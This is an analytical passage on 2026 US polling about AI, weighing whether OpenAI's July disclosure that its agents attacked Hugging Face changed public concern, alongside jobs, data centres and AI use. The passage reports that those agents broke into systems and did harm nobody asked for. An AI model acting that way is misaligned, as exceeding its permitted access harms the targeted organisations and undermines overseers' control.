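In March 2026, 55% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share at 53% in September, about two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Concern therefore rose in the year before the attack but changed little in the six months around it.

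Fear that AI could threaten humanity also seems to have changed little over several years of public AI failures. In early October, 62% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the wording was different and that poll was not limited to voters.

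People do change their minds about AI on some subjects. In the same October poll, 57% of voters said the government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike, up from 49% in August 2025. The conflict with Iran may be one reason, and the break-in may be another, though a less obvious one.

Reuters/Ipsos has also asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 36% said yes in August and 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The difference between two polls with margins of error of about three points each has a margin of about four, so this rise could be chance. Both polls came after OpenAI's disclosure in July, so comparing them can't show what effect the disclosure had. The September figure was the highest in the series, so there is no sign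 of a bigger jump over the summer that had faded by then.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania collected a good baseline just before the disclosure. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, then interviewed most of them again between 16 June and 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI admitted its part. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change too small to mean much. If Annenberg surveys the same people again, it can measure how individuals' views changed after July.

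Polls repeated over a longer period suggest that opinion was becoming more negative anyway. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that 52% of Americans thought AI would hurt society more than help it, up from 44% in 2025. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. According to Gallup figures cited in The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

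The break-in therefore doesn't seem to have made Americans much more worried about AI in general. It may still have raised concern by a few points, which polls of this size can easily miss. Concern might also have fallen without it, as it had for two years in Gallup's surveys. Quinnipiac's figures offer little support for the newsletter post that reported very fast growth in concern since the start of 2026, although people who were already worried may have started to pay more attention.

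### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked many other questions about AI in September and October, as the companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

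| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Adults | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | 55% say slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Adults | 64% say AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
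| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October | 3,526 registered voters, among 4,506 adults | 62% say AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | Adults | 57% say AI is bad for society, 42% say it is good |

These results depend heavily on wording. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI's impact on society was negative, and about three weeks later 57% in the ABC poll called AI bad for society. Opinion almost certainly did not shift by 18 points in that time. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly all of the ABC respondents chose a side.

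Questions about extinction vary in the same way. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a "high risk" that AI would lead to human extinction. More than twice that share told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. People can be concerned about a disaster even if they believe it is unlikely.

A high figure in September is also weak evidence that opinion changed in July unless there is an earlier poll to compare it with. In February, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 63% thought the pace of AI was too fast, according to AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*. AP-NORC's September figure was almost the same, at 64%. The two organisations may have worded the question differently, but their results give no reason to think that the break-in changed many minds about speed.

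Publication dates can mislead too. Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), a Greek news report from November, reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. In this survey by Chapman University, 51.9% were afraid that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. But Chapman had interviewed its 1,221 adults in April, three months before the break-in. AI could also hardly have made the list in earlier years, because Chapman had not previously included questions specifically about it.

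Hart Research conducted a later poll mostly in the last days before the November election, interviewing 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states between 26 October and 3 November. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*, 88% wanted the party's next presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 83% wanted the candidate to refuse money from AI companies. A group that campaigns for AI regulation presented the results at its own event for Democratic strategists. The results may be accurate, but they describe only one party's most active voters.

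People can also support AI regulation without caring enough to base their vote on it. In late August, a month after OpenAI's disclosure, Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,215 adults to name the most important problem facing the country, and 22% chose the economy, unemployment and jobs (Ipsos, 2026). AI was not a listed category, and only 7% gave an answer outside the list. Some people who chose the economy may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI, but there is little sign that the break-in had become a major national concern.

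### Jobs, data centres, executives and agents

Americans had at least four reasons to worry about AI in 2026: the incidents, layoffs that companies linked to AI, higher electricity bills caused by data centres, and warnings from the people who build AI.

Fear of losing jobs to AI was widespread before the break-in. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults that ended on 8 June, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI*. By October, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers and 60% for illegal immigration. People may support stricter rules for AI because they worry it will work well enough to replace them, without having learned anything from its failures.

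The data-centre dispute clearly had its own effect on public opinion. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, while expectations of AI's overall impact hardly changed. Opposition rose among both Democrats and Republicans. A data centre is easier to see and fight than a model's bad behaviour, because residents know where it will be built and which officials can refuse permission.

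Executives' calls for a slowdown probably reached more people than the details of the break-in did. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted slower development and more oversight. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but a warning may be more persuasive when it comes from people who would lose money by acting on it. The break-in may also have influenced opinion indirectly, by helping to persuade the executives to speak out.

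The polls are only weak evidence of what people learned from the incidents themselves. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking, the highest share for any risk, while 65% saw a high risk to many jobs. That fits a summer of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems, but the poll has no earlier figure to show whether concern had risen.

When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents doing harm. At Hugging Face, the agents did harm that nobody had asked them to do, so most people seem to worry more about a danger other than the one this incident revealed. The misdirection argument would predict this, although people aren't necessarily wrong, because criminals do use AI.

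A survey experiment could separate these causes better. A pollster would show a randomly chosen half of the respondents a short account of the break-in and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. Because the split is random, the difference between the two groups' answers would measure the effect of the account. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about four percentage points.

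The pollster could also write two versions, one stressing that Hugging Face contained the attack and the other that the same behaviour could have shut down a hospital. Research on near misses suggests that the second would make people more cautious. But many respondents would already have heard of the break-in, which would shrink the measured effect. Any change in opinion during a five-minute survey may also reverse within a week.

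### Worried users

More Americans used AI even as they grew more worried about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it every day rose from 14% to 21%. Quinnipiac's measure of concern rose by 11 points over a period that includes these months. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots grew from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026.

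Use has kept growing since the break-in. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide by late September 2026, up from 800 million about a year earlier. Americans are a small part of that total, so it doesn't measure how American users reacted to the news.

By contrast, an Annenberg survey found that the share of adults who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Students may have needed it less once classes ended. The drop can't be a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure, because Annenberg had finished its interviews by then.

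The people who worry about AI and the people who use it are partly different groups. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. But the groups overlap a good deal. In June, 73% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they were worried about the increased use of AI, and 40% used it regularly. Those figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of Americans, or about a third of regular users, were worried and used AI regularly.

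People can reasonably fear AI and still use it. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but 42% said it was good for society. Someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs doesn't save any by giving up a chatbot, and may fall behind colleagues who keep using one. Their employer may also require them to use AI. People who fear that a future model will escape human control have even less reason to stop using today's models for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. For the same reason, 60% of Annenberg's heaviest users opposed new data centres in their area, almost the same share as among other respondents.

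Public concern about AI is therefore more likely to lead to support for laws than to a drop in use, since one user who gives up AI changes almost nothing and a law can bind everyone at once. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### Whether people check more

Levels of concern and use don't show whether people check AI's answers more often. Someone terrified of extinction may still paste a chatbot's answer into a report without reading it, and an enthusiast may verify every figure. The Berlin experiments suggest that polls about trust could also miss a change in checking.

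People who check a larger share of AI answers can still accept more answers unchecked if they also ask more questions. Suppose an office asks an AI system 100 questions a week and checks 20% of the answers. A year later, after reading about several AI failures, the staff check 30%, but they now ask 150 questions a week. The number of answers they accept unchecked has risen from 80 to 105 a week.

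Few pollsters ask whether people check AI's answers. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from May 2026, found that most Americans were generally comfortable with AI, but that most also used it with caution or had concerns about it. The latter group may include both people who check a chatbot's answers and people who only dislike the industry. "Caution" could also mean keeping private information out of a chatbot, which does not help catch its mistakes.

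A poll for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, came closer to measuring whether people check AI's output. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,747 adults between 10 and 19 July and asked workers how much they edit what AI produces. Editing is only a rough substitute for checking, because a worker can improve a paragraph's style and leave a false figure in it. People may also overstate how careful they are. But Ipsos finished the survey two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it could repeat the question to find out whether workers have edited more since then.
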